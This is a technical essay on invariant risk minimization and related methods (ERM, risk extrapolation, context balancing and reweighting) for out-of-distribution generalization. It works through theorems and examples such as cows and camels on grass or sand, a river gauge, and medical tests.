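A predictor can be invariant in the training environments without using any causes. The simplest example is a constant prediction, which passed the test in the cow and camel photographs. A constant would normally fail over all valid interventions, since a wetter climate raises the average level of the river. But a few environments may not reveal this failure, even if experimenters have intervened on every cause.

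Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes, $A$ and $B$:

$$B\leftarrow -A+N_B,\qquad Y\leftarrow A+B+N_Y$$

In the ordinary data, $A$ cancels out and $Y$ equals $N_B+N_Y$. One experiment sets $A$ to zero, which leaves $Y$ the same. Another sets $B$ to zero, so that $Y$ equals $A+N_Y$. If $A$ and $N_B$ have the same distribution, then $Y$ has the same distribution in all three environments, and a constant prediction is invariant. Invariant causal prediction then identifies no causes, because the empty subset passes its invariance test. IRM picks the most accurate invariant predictor, which here is $A+B$.

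Selecting by accuracy helps in this case, but it does harm when an effect of $Y$ passes the invariance test, because effects are often better predictors than causes. For example, a disease causes the result of a medical test, which is positive for 90% of sick people and negative for 90% of healthy people. In two hospitals where half of the patients are sick, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease, so the test result is an invariant feature. In a third hospital, where only 10% are sick, the chance falls to 50% even though the test works as before.

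An effect of $Y$ is therefore invariant if its mechanism and the distribution of $Y$ are the same in every training environment, and IRM then cannot reject it. In the river example, the gauge works identically in both environments, so IRM rejects it only because the river's level varies more in one than in the other.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) offers a proof that any predictor using non-causal features must fail in some environment. One step assumes that a feature whose link with the label never changes is "invariant and hence causal". That holds only if, for every non-causal feature, the environments include an environment that breaks its link with the label, and the two hospitals with equal rates of disease don't meet this condition.

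The opposite error is also possible, because a true cause can fail the test if the classifier is too simple. *GRIT* (2025) gives an example in which $Y=Z^3$ everywhere and $Z$ takes the values $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, symmetrically around zero. If $t$ is the share of examples at $\pm2$, the best straight line through the origin has slope

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[ZY]}{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}=\frac{1+15t}{1+3t}$$

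The slope is 2 when $t=1/9$ and 3 when $t=1/3$. The same law connects $Z$ and $Y$ in both environments, but no single linear classifier is optimal in both.

### Do images cause their labels?

A photograph may not contain any causes of its label. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue that recognizing handwritten digits is an *anticausal* problem, meaning that it requires predicting a cause from its effect. A person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism from cause to effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, if sevens become rarer, people still draw them the same way, but an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a 7, as with the medical test.

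The causal argument is hard to apply if the label causes the image. Every feature of the image is then an effect of $Y$, so a predictor restricted to the direct causes of $Y$ would have no features to use.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom takes the opposing view that pixels cause the label, since most labels in image datasets come from people who looked at the image and wrote down what they saw. Datasets often use several annotators per image to make the label almost certain, so the probability of a label given the whole image should be nearly the same across environments.

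This saves the causal argument but removes much of the reason for IRM. As the other student replies, ERM has a good chance of succeeding if the label depends on the image in the same way in every environment. ERM could still fail if there are too few examples, the model has too little capacity, or new environments contain kinds of images missing from the training data. A network's reliance on grass would then come from one of these problems, not from a change in how labels depend on images.

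Both sides can be right about different datasets, because the answer depends on where the labels come from. The dialogue mentions X-ray images labeled with biopsy results. In that case, the tumor causes both the image and the label, and nobody derives the label from the image.

The direction of causation also affects what a method should hold constant. In an anticausal problem, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning how each label produces its inputs, then applying Bayes' rule with the new label frequencies. A hospital that knows that only 10% of its patients are sick can calculate the 50% figure without retraining. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) instead adds a second constraint to IRM, that the features of each class should have the same distribution in every environment.

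Requiring features to match across environments within each class can do harm in a causal problem. Suppose one country has mostly Highland cattle and another mostly Friesians. The shapes of cows then differ between the countries, so the constraint would rule out shape as a feature, even though each shape indicates a cow equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when only the mix of inputs changes, this constraint almost always rules out every useful invariant representation.

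### How many environments a linear model needs

The main theorem in the IRM paper avoids this dispute, because it assumes only that some features have a stable link with the label, whether or not they are causes:

$$Y^e=\gamma\cdot Z_1^e+\varepsilon^e,\qquad X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e)$$

Here $Z_1$ contains the stable features, $\gamma$ contains their weights, and $\varepsilon$ is zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1$. The spurious features $Z_2$ may be correlated in any way with both $Z_1$ and the noise. The model receives only $X$, a mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ produced by the matrix $S$. The theorem requires that some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

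Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions and $r$ the *rank* of $\Phi$, which is the number of independent features that it keeps. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a linear predictor is invariant in the training environments, it is invariant in all environments, provided that there are at least

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and that these lie in *linear general position*, which means that they differ from one another in enough ways.

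To make this exact, let $x$ be the difference between a predictor's coefficients and the correct ones. Half the gradient of its risk in environment $e$ is then

$$q_e=\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$$

The environments are in general position if, for every non-zero $x$, the vectors $q_e$ together span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

If a classifier is optimal on top of $\Phi$, no change in how it uses those features can lower the risk. The gradient of the risk in every environment must therefore lie in the $d-r$ dimensions that $\Phi$ discards. For a wrong predictor, the gradients from the different environments together span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so they cannot all lie in the discarded ones, and only the correct predictor satisfies the theorem's conditions.

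Suppose that the input has ten dimensions and $\Phi$ keeps five features. The formula gives $10-5+10/5=7$. General position requires more than seven environments, so the minimum is eight. $\Phi$ discards five directions, but with eight environments in general position, the gradients of any wrong predictor span at least six.

Keeping fewer features takes more environments, because the gradients can lie in a larger space. The formula gives 13 for two features and 19 for one. Keeping more than five may be impossible, because $\Phi$ has to discard every direction through which the spurious features reveal the noise. If there are five such directions, $\Phi$ can keep at most five features.

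General position is the hard assumption to check, because it depends on how the inputs correlate with $\varepsilon$, which nobody observes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the exceptions have measure zero, so environments with randomly chosen covariance matrices would almost never be exceptions. But real environments don't differ at random, and their own river example is an exception. Only $s$ varies there, and for the rule that always predicts zero, $q_e=-s\,(1,2)$. These vectors are all multiples of $(1,2)$, so the environments are not in general position, however many there are. IRM still finds the right rule from two environments because it also minimizes the risk, and predicting zero is less accurate.

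The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten features, the formula gives more than 850 environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic and report that two were often enough in practice. They also looked for a similar condition for nonlinear models, but did not find one they could prove almost always holds.

### When IRM minimizes the worst-case risk

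Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the linear model altogether. They divide the input into a stable part $X_1$ and a remainder $X_2$. The set of all environments contains every distribution in which $Y$ depends on $X_1$ in one fixed way, and anything else may vary. $\Phi$ and $w$ can be any continuous functions. They prove that every solution of the two-level IRM problem, with the constraint written as a conditional independence, also minimizes the worst-case risk if these conditions hold:

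| Condition | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|
| Any features that are invariant in the training environments are invariant in all environments | No known way to verify it in this setting |
| The training environments together cover every possible value of $X_1$ | Hard, since $X_1$ is unknown |
| The feature space has more dimensions than $X_1$ | Easy to satisfy by making it large |
| For squared error, the probability density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous | Plausible for many measurements |
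| For cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible for every value of $X_1$ | False if some examples are unambiguous |

The first of the proof's two parts resembles the argument of Ahuja and colleagues. For any predictor and any environment, there is another environment with the same $X_1$ and $Y$ in which $X_2$ is pure noise. In that environment, the predictor can do no better than the average of $Y$ given $X_1$, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than this average.

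The other part shows that features which are invariant in all environments can depend only on $X_1$. Suppose $\Phi$ also responded to the landscape. A blurred shape could be either animal, and in one environment every such cow might stand on grass and every such camel on sand, while in another the landscapes are swapped. The same value of $\Phi$ then corresponds to a cow in one environment and a camel in the other, so $\Phi$ is not invariant.

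The first condition in the table is demanding. The two training countries differ only in having 80% or 90% of cows on grass, yet they must rule out every continuous feature that these complete reversals, which belong to the set of all environments, would rule out. Toyota and Fukumizu write that sufficient conditions for this are not yet known in their setting, so the theorem replaces the question of whether IRM works with another open question.

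The condition on labels is also restrictive. If annotators agree completely on an image, it has only one possible label, and the cross-entropy theorem does not apply. This excludes the ideal case in the argument that images cause their labels. Toyota and Fukumizu also assume that training solves the two-level problem exactly, so their result does not cover IRMv1.

### Comparing IRM and ERM with limited data

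These theorems assume that the distributions in the training environments are known. Ahuja and colleagues instead study how many examples are enough, using a version of IRM that minimizes the risk while keeping the gradient penalty below a small threshold $\epsilon$. That number depends on the kind of change between environments.

One kind is *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the average label for a given input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor, which is also the best one for new environments. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of candidate predictors, $L$ a bound on the loss, $L'$ a bound on its gradient, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk, these numbers of examples are enough:

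$$n_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

With a million candidates, $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so the small difference doesn't prove that ERM is more efficient, but the theory gives no reason to prefer IRM under covariate shift.

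The picture changes when the input contains effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it. ERM then keeps using these features however much data it gets. For a linear model, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's coefficients come within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct ones with

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. With the same numbers as before, about 28,000 examples bring the coefficients within 0.32 of the correct ones. Precision is expensive, since halving this distance takes 16 times as many examples.

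The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The candidates must include the correct predictor and exclude any whose coefficients are all close to zero, which rules out the constant predictor by assumption. The environments must satisfy a stricter form of general position with $r=1$, the case that needs the most environments. For a polynomial relationship of degree $p$ in $n$ dimensions, the number of environments must grow as $n^p$, so a cubic relationship in ten dimensions needs roughly 100 times as many as a linear one. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof for the linear case, which Ahuja and colleagues later corrected without changing the main findings.

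To use this comparison, we have to know which kind of change the data contain. Ahuja and colleagues note that many human-labeled datasets may not contain any effects of the label, which would put them under covariate shift. With a few discrete variables, we could check by comparing the average label for the same input across environments. We cannot do this directly with photographs, because the same photograph almost never appears in two environments. We would have to group similar images, and the result would depend on which features define "similar".

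## When uniform weighting over contexts gives the same answer

Giving every context equal weight, a seemingly simpler way than IRM to solve the cow and camel problem, could mean either of two operations. *Environment weighting* multiplies each country's risk by a number before adding the risks, so that a country with few photographs can count as much as one with many. This leaves the shortcut in place. *Context balancing* weights the individual photographs so that grass and sand are equally common among cows, and also among camels. This can remove the shortcut, and under certain conditions it leads to the same predictor as IRM.

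### Weighting whole environments

Give each environment a weight $q_e\ge 0$, not all zero, and keep the feature extractor $\Phi$ fixed. A classifier $w$ then meets the IRM constraint if and only if, for every choice of weights, it minimizes

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} q_e\,R^e(w\circ\Phi)$$

If no other classifier has a lower risk than $w$ in any environment, then none has a lower weighted sum of risks, because the weights are non-negative. Conversely, if $w$ minimizes every weighted sum, it minimizes the sums that put all the weight on a single environment, so it minimizes the risk in each environment.

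Uniform weights are one of these infinitely many choices, and training with them is ERM on environments of equal size. Suppose the landscape is the only feature. With equal weights on the two countries, the best estimate is that an animal on grass has an 85% chance of being a cow. If the first country has three times the weight of the second, the best estimate is 82.5%. IRM excludes the landscape because the best classifier changes with the weights, which training with a single set of weights cannot reveal.

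With other weights, the rule still relies on the gauge. In the river example, the risk of any rule is linear in $s$, so every weighting acts like a single environment with $s$ between 10 and 20. The gauge coefficient therefore stays between $10/11$ and $20/21$.

The same limit applies to methods that minimize the worst risk among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the risks. In the river example, every rule's risk is at least as high at $s=20$ as at $s=10$, so minimizing the worst risk puts all the weight on $s=20$. This gives a gauge coefficient of $20/21$, even higher than ERM's $15/16$. One variant first subtracts the variance of $Y$ from each risk so that noisy environments do not dominate. It puts all the weight on $s=10$ instead and gives a coefficient of $10/11$.

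### IRM in terms of information

With uniform weights and cross-entropy, one can write the whole IRM problem in terms of information. Treat the environment $E$ as a random variable that takes each value equally often, and allow any classifier. The lowest average risk for a single shared classifier is then the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\Phi)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. If each environment may have its own classifier, the lowest average risk is $H(Y\mid\Phi,E)$. The difference between them is a conditional mutual information:

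$$H(Y\mid\Phi)-H(Y\mid\Phi,E)=I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\ge 0$$

This difference is zero exactly when one classifier is optimal in every environment. IRM therefore becomes

$$\min_\Phi\ H(Y\mid\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Y;E\mid\Phi)=0$$

ERM with the same weights keeps the objective and drops the constraint. To see the effect, take the two countries again, with the background matching the animal in 80% and 90% of photographs, but suppose that the animals are now harder to make out, so that shape is right only 75% of the time. In bits, the two quantities are:

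| Features kept | $H(Y\mid\Phi)$ | $I(Y;E\mid\Phi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.811 | 0 |
| Landscape | 0.610 | 0.014 |
| Shape and landscape | 0.511 | 0.012 |

ERM keeps both features because they leave the least uncertainty. IRM keeps only shape, which leaves the least uncertainty among the options with a zero in the last column. The violation that rules out the landscape is only about a seventieth of a bit, so detecting it reliably would take many photographs. Satisfying the constraint has a much larger effect, adding 0.3 bits of uncertainty per photograph on the training data.

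*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) turns the constraint into a training method. It trains one predictor on only the selected features and another on those features plus the environment. If the second predictor does better, the features are not invariant. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), which infers the environments, uses the related fact that the gradients of the loss do not vary between environments when $I(Y;E\mid\Phi)=0$.

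In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) maximize $I(Y;\Phi)$ over features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment. This objective is the same as in the information form, because $I(Y;\Phi)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\Phi)$ and $H(Y)$ does not depend on the features. But their constraint covers all environments in which the predictor has to work, not only those in the training data.

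Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that the solution minimizes the worst-case risk under two conditions. First, one invariant feature must be enough to compute all the others. Second, every environment must have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds nothing to some invariant feature. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass, a scene that a photographer could recreate in a studio with the same light and wind but a blank background. If the set of environments contained only animals in their natural habitats, the background would always help, so the animal's appearance alone would not be the best feature. If the set included complete darkness, the appearance would not be invariant, because photographs taken in it would be black.

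The uniform weights in this formulation are a convention. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out that there may be no probability distribution over the environments, because experimenters choose them. It therefore defines invariance without one. The constraint has the same solutions for any strictly positive weights, because it only compares the environments with each other, but the weights can affect which invariant feature has the lowest entropy.

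Whether the constraint is worth imposing depends on the new environments. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) compares features that remove the environment's effect with features used in a model that represents this effect as an added offset. The features used with the offset have lower irreducible error exactly when the extra information they keep about the label within environments exceeds their extra dependence on the environment. This comparison assumes that new photographs come from the same mixture of environments. Under that assumption, keeping the landscape would give lower irreducible error in the two countries, but it would not protect against the third country, where the background matches in only 10% of photographs.

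### Negative weights and equal risks

Environment weighting becomes more powerful if some weights may be negative. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced this idea as *risk extrapolation* (REx). One version minimizes

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e q_e=1,\ \ q_e\ge q_{\min}$$

With $q_{\min}=0$, this is the worst risk among the training environments. With two environments and $q_{\min}=-1$, it puts a weight of 2 on the worse environment and $-1$ on the better one. The objective then describes a hypothetical environment that lies beyond the worse one, in the direction in which the two differ. As $q_{\min}$ falls further, the method comes closer to requiring equal risks everywhere. A simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

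$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

For the cows and camels, this identifies shape as the right feature. Shape is wrong in 25% of photographs in both countries, so a rule based on it has equal risks. A rule that benefits from the landscape does better in the country where the background matches more often, so its risks differ.

In the river example, REx points to the wrong feature. For a rule $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$, the two risks are equal only if

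$$(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2=0$$

which requires $b=1$ and $a=0$. Exact equality of risks therefore selects the gauge alone, the opposite of IRM's answer. The gauge reading differs from the river's level by noise of variance 1 in both environments, while the rule based on rainfall has a risk of 10 in one and 20 in the other. Finite negative weights move in the same direction. With weights of 2 and $-1$, the objective corresponds to $s=30$, and the gauge coefficient rises to $30/31$.

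Negative weights could also recover the rainfall rule, but only if the negative weight fell on the noisier environment. Weights of 1.99 on $s=10$ and $-0.99$ on $s=20$ correspond to $s=0.1$ and give coefficients of 0.91 on rainfall and 0.09 on the gauge. REx never uses such weights, because it always extrapolates toward the environment with the higher risk.

The theory behind REx does not cover the river example, because it assumes that the noise in $Y$ stays the same across environments, and in the river example the noise doubles. One of its theorems covers linear systems with squared error, where experimenters set each variable other than $Y$ to three different values. If a rule has equal risk in all of these environments, its coefficients are the causal ones, because the risk of a wrong rule is a quadratic function of the value that the experimenter sets, and a quadratic function can take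 the same value at most twice. The REx paper reports that the method did poorly on simulated tasks where the noise in $Y$ changes between environments, and that IRM did better.

Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM has little to offer over ERM when only the mix of inputs changes. REx still helps in this case, because it pushes a model of limited capacity to do better on inputs that are rare in the training data. However, REx cannot distinguish underfitting from noisy data, so it may make a model's predictions worse in an easy environment to match its performance in a hard one.

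### Balancing the contexts within each class

Context balancing requires a label for the context of every training example. Suppose there are $K$ contexts, and let $P$ be the distribution of the pooled training data. Each example with label $y$ and context $c$ receives the weight

$$u(y,c)=\frac{1}{K\,P(C=c\mid Y=y)}$$

The factor $K$ only makes the average weight equal to 1. Let $S$ be the stable feature, such as the animal's shape, and make three assumptions:

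- Within each class, the stable feature is independent of the context: $S\perp C\mid Y$.
- The rest of the input depends only on the context and on chance.
- Every context occurs in every class.

The weighted data then have the distribution

$$Q(y,s,c)=P(y)\,P(s\mid y)\,P(c\mid y)\cdot\frac{1}{K\,P(c\mid y)}=\frac{P(y)\,P(s\mid y)}{K}$$

The context no longer appears on the right-hand side, so it is independent of the label and the stable feature together. It follows that

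$$Q(y\mid s,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\,P(s\mid y')}=P(y\mid s)$$

Given enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM with cross-entropy or squared error on the balanced data therefore learns to predict from $P(Y\mid S)$ without using the context.

IRM also selects this predictor if two conditions hold. First, $P(Y)$ and $P(S\mid Y)$ are the same in every environment. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y\mid S)$ is then also the same in every environment, so $S$ meets the IRM constraint. Second, the environments differ enough that every more accurate set of features violates the constraint.

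Across the two countries, the background matches the animal in 85% of photographs. Among 1,000 photographs, 425 show a cow on grass, 75 a cow on sand, 425 a camel on sand and 75 a camel on grass. A matching photograph gets a weight of $1/(2\times0.85)$, or 0.59, and a mismatched one gets $1/(2\times0.15)$, or 3.33. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250. The table gives the probability that the animal is a cow, first within each country, and then as ERM would learn it from the pooled data before and after balancing.

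| Animal looks like | Background | First country | Second country | Pooled data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Cow | Sand | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Camel | Grass | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Camel | Sand | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

On the pooled data, a cow-shaped animal on sand is more likely to be a camel, so ERM again relies on the landscape and fails in the third country. After balancing, the predictor relies on shape and is right 75% of the time in all three countries.

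Balancing has a statistical price, because a few photographs now carry much of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average about as precisely. As a share of the original sample, it is one divided by the average squared weight:

$$\frac{1}{0.85\times0.588^2+0.15\times3.333^2}\approx 0.51$$

The 1,000 photographs are thus worth about 510.

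### The closest published theorems

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove a result close to this derivation in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, but with a different notion of invariance. They assume that the label and the context together produce the image, and that the label affects the image only through features recoverable from the image. They consider a family of distributions in which the link between label and context may change in any way, while the share of each label stays the same. A predictor is *risk-invariant* if its risk is the same for every distribution in this family.

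Their theorem states that the best predictor on data where label and context are independent uses only the features that the label affects, and that no risk-invariant predictor has a lower risk. To obtain such data, they weight each example by $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$. Like context balancing, this makes the context independent of the label, but it preserves how common each context is overall. Grass and sand are equally common overall here, so the weights are again 0.59 and 3.33.

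Neither risk invariance nor IRM's constraint implies the other. In the river example, the rainfall rule meets IRM's constraint but has unequal risks, while the gauge rule has equal risks but violates the constraint. In the cow and camel example, both conditions lead to the same predictor because the share of cows and the reliability of shape don't change across environments.

There is a similar link to fairness. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies *separation*, a criterion that requires predictions to be independent of a group attribute once the true label is known. Its example is a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Separation requires the model's scores to have the same distribution for women and men among patients with pneumonia, and also among healthy patients. In the animal example, the attribute would be the background.

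Makar and D'Amour prove that separation implies risk invariance. The risk in any member of the family is a weighted average of the risks for each combination of label and group. Separation makes the two groups' risks equal within each label, so changing the mix of groups does not change the average. The converse is only partly true, because risk invariance makes the average loss within each label equal for both groups, but the predictions could still have different distributions. However, the best risk-invariant predictor does satisfy separation, so both criteria have the same best predictor.

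A different fairness criterion, independence, conflicts with risk invariance. It requires a model to make each prediction at the same overall rate in both groups. On the unbalanced photographs, the model would have to predict "cow" as often on grass as on sand. A model that classifies by shape cannot do this when 85% of the animals on grass are cows.

### When each background is an environment

So far, each environment has been a country with photographs on both backgrounds. Someone with context labels might instead treat all the photographs on grass as one environment and all those on sand as another, but IRM fails with this split unless further weighting is applied.

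In the pooled data, a cow-shaped animal is a cow with probability 0.94 on grass and 0.35 on sand, because 85% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 15% on sand. Shape alone therefore violates the IRM constraint, although it is equally reliable on both backgrounds. A feature extractor that discards everything violates it for the same reason.

Keeping both shape and landscape passes the test because, as with the watermarked photographs, no feature value occurs in both environments. The IRM solution is then the ERM solution on the pooled data, which has no IRMv1 penalty because it is already optimal in each environment. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this objection to using the context as the environment in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. For example, if digits are colored red or green, one environment contains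 only red images and the other only green ones, so neither IRM nor REx has to discard color.

Balancing the labels within each background makes shape invariant. When cows and camels are equally common on grass and equally common on sand, both probabilities become 0.75. Shape and landscape together still pass the test, but the landscape no longer improves the prediction, so including it doesn't change the predictor. ERM on these balanced data would find the same predictor, because balancing removes the shortcut. With unlimited data, the IRM constraint therefore adds nothing.

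In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) state the general requirement as a *label balance criterion*, under which every group must have the same label proportions. They consider groups that depend only on the spurious features and the label, and assume that stable and spurious features are independent within each class. They prove that if the proportions differ, no predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint can also be independent of the spurious features given the label.

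Their other criterion, *falsity exposure*, requires that the groups reveal every spurious link. If some function of the spurious features predicts the label equally well in all groups, the best invariant predictor will use it. Suppose that in both countries, 70% of cows and 30% of camels stood behind a fence. Splitting the data by country would not reveal that the link between fences and cows is spurious, and balancing grass and sand would not remove that link.

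These criteria can fail badly on real data. Chen and colleagues examined groups that an existing algorithm had inferred in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Their method therefore balances the labels within each group before applying IRM or REx.

### The claim that balance makes the problem trivial

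Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) come closest to stating the equivalence in general terms, in *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*. They claim that if the contexts were evenly distributed in every class, OOD generalization "would be trivial", because ordinary training would remove the context by itself. In their account, ERM on balanced data achieves invariance passively, as a randomized trial does, while IRM on imbalanced data achieves it by active intervention.

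The claim about balanced data agrees with the derivation above if its three assumptions hold. The account of IRM is harder to defend. Qi and colleagues use the contexts as environments and argue that a classifier can work in all of them only by removing the context. But a flexible classifier can keep the context and learn a separate rule for each one, as the example with grass and sand shows. *Supplementary Materials for "Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa"* contains proofs that inverse probability weighting gives a robust classifier and that the proposed method recovers the context, but no proof that IRM and ERM on balanced data have the same solution.

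Their practical contribution is a way to balance contexts that nobody has labeled. It reverses the usual roles by treating each class as an environment:

1. A network learns features that distinguish the images within a class from one another. An IRM penalty pushes it toward features that work equally well in every class, so that they describe the context and not the class.
2. A second classifier tries to predict the class from these context features alone.
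3. The final classifier trains on all the images, with more weight on those that the context-based classifier gets wrong.

An image of a cow on sand would get a high weight, because its background suggests a camel.

Qi and colleagues tested the claim about balance by training on digits whose ten colors were evenly distributed in every class. ERM's accuracy stayed stable across test sets that linked color to digit differently, and their method did about as well. Earlier reweighting methods did much worse than ERM because they treated features of the digit as context and assigned harmful weights. These results support the claim for a dataset where the main assumption held by construction, since the experimenters chose the colors independently of the shapes.

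On imbalanced data, their method improved on ERM by amounts that varied widely. These are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Share of training images with the usual context | ERM | Qi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 99.9% | 20.4 | 66.7 |
| Colored digits | 95% | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| Small photographs with added corruptions | 95% | 39.9 | 53.8 |
| Photographs of human actions | 99% | 52.9 | 55.3 |
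| Photographs of human actions | 95% | 65.2 | 67.9 |

The gains were large where the experimenters built the context into the images and small for the photographs of human actions. On those photographs, strong image augmentation, which both methods used, made a much bigger difference than the weights, raising ERM's accuracy from 35.2% to 52.9% in the more imbalanced setting. Qi and colleagues also used a fifth of the unbiased test set to choose the best models, so the method relied on some unbiased data.

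The method of Qi and colleagues sometimes confuses context with class when the two are not independent. In the action photographs, for example, pools appear almost only with diving. The researchers conclude that only outside knowledge could fix this.

### Where the two methods come apart

Context balancing requires the background of every photograph, or a good estimate of it, but works with data from a single country. IRM requires only a record of which country each photograph came from, and it can reject a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as a local breed of dog that appears beside cows more often in one country than in the other.

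Neither method can learn from combinations that never occur. If no cow in the data stands on sand, $P(\text{sand}\mid\text{cow})$ is zero and the weight is infinite. Makar and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the training data to include every combination of label and context that could appear later. A context missing from the data altogether, such as snow, receives no weight, and the derivation does not show how a trained network would respond to it.

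The methods can also disagree if cows are rarer in one country than in the other. Shape then violates the IRM constraint, as the medical test did across hospitals with different rates of disease. Context balancing on the pooled data still gives a shape-based predictor, with probabilities that fit the average country.

A more basic problem arises when $S$ depends on $C$ within a class. Suppose that tall grass hides the animals' legs, so that shape indicates the correct animal 60% of the time on grass and 90% on sand. ERM on balanced data gives shape less weight on grass and is still right 75% of the time in all three countries. But only the empty representation meets IRM's constraint, so IRM can use neither shape nor background. Any way of sorting the four combinations of shape and background into two or more groups leaves at least one group in which the share of cows differs between the two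 training countries.

Makar and D'Amour give a medical example of such an interaction, in which heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model that ignored age would lose information needed to interpret the signal.

In other cases of this kind, balancing is not safe either. Puli and colleagues describe an input with two measurements, where $y$ is the label and $z$ the context, which they call a *nuisance*:

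$$x_1=y-z+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=y+z+\text{noise}$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ contains no $z$, so it would be a stable feature. But $x_1$ is noisier, so ERM on balanced data gives $x_2$ more weight, and some of $z$ remains in the prediction. This does little harm while $z$ is independent of $y$. If $z$ later becomes strongly linked to $y$ so that the remaining $z$ term pushes the prediction the wrong way, the prediction can be worse than one that ignores the input.

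Their method, nuisance-randomized distillation, therefore adds a constraint to balancing. It first weights the data, or generates new data, so that label and nuisance are independent. It then looks for the features $r(X)$ that are most informative about the label in these data, subject to $I(Y;Z\mid r(X))=0$. This is the information form of IRM with the nuisance in place of the environment, applied after balancing. Puli and colleagues prove that if one feature satisfying the constraint makes all others that satisfy it redundant, the solution is at least as good as any of them, whatever the relationship between label and nuisance. When the whole image already satisfies the constraint, as it does if the background is fully visible, ERM on balanced data needs no correction.

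In practice, they use a stronger constraint that is easier to train, and they don't need anyone to label the backgrounds. In a test with water birds and land birds, they used the outer border of each photograph as the nuisance. The background matched the bird in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. On the test images, ERM reached 66% accuracy, the weighting version of their method reached 83%, and a model trained on evenly mixed backgrounds reached 90%. The method also raised accuracy from 37% to 61% for pneumonia in X-rays from two sources, where the correlation between source and disease reversed in a similar way. Balancing with an imperfect record of the context recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it for the birds.

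Extreme weights are a problem even when all the assumptions hold. In the colored digits with a 99.9% link between color and class, 60,000 training images with exact balancing weights would have an effective sample size of only about 74. Makar and colleagues note that weighting alone removes the shortcut only as the dataset grows very large, and otherwise gives estimates with high variance. They add a penalty that pushes the features to have the same distribution in each context on the weighted data. Without the weights, this penalty would favor the wrong features, because cows are more common on grass.

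Weighting may also have little effect on a large network. If the network can memorize every training example, as in the set-up of Bayat and colleagues, it can bring every loss close to zero, and multiplying a loss that small by 3.33 changes little. An alternative is to discard examples until all groups are the same size, which would leave 300 of the 1,000 photographs. Puli and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this makes models more robust than weighting does, though it is impractical when the nuisance is as detailed as an image border.

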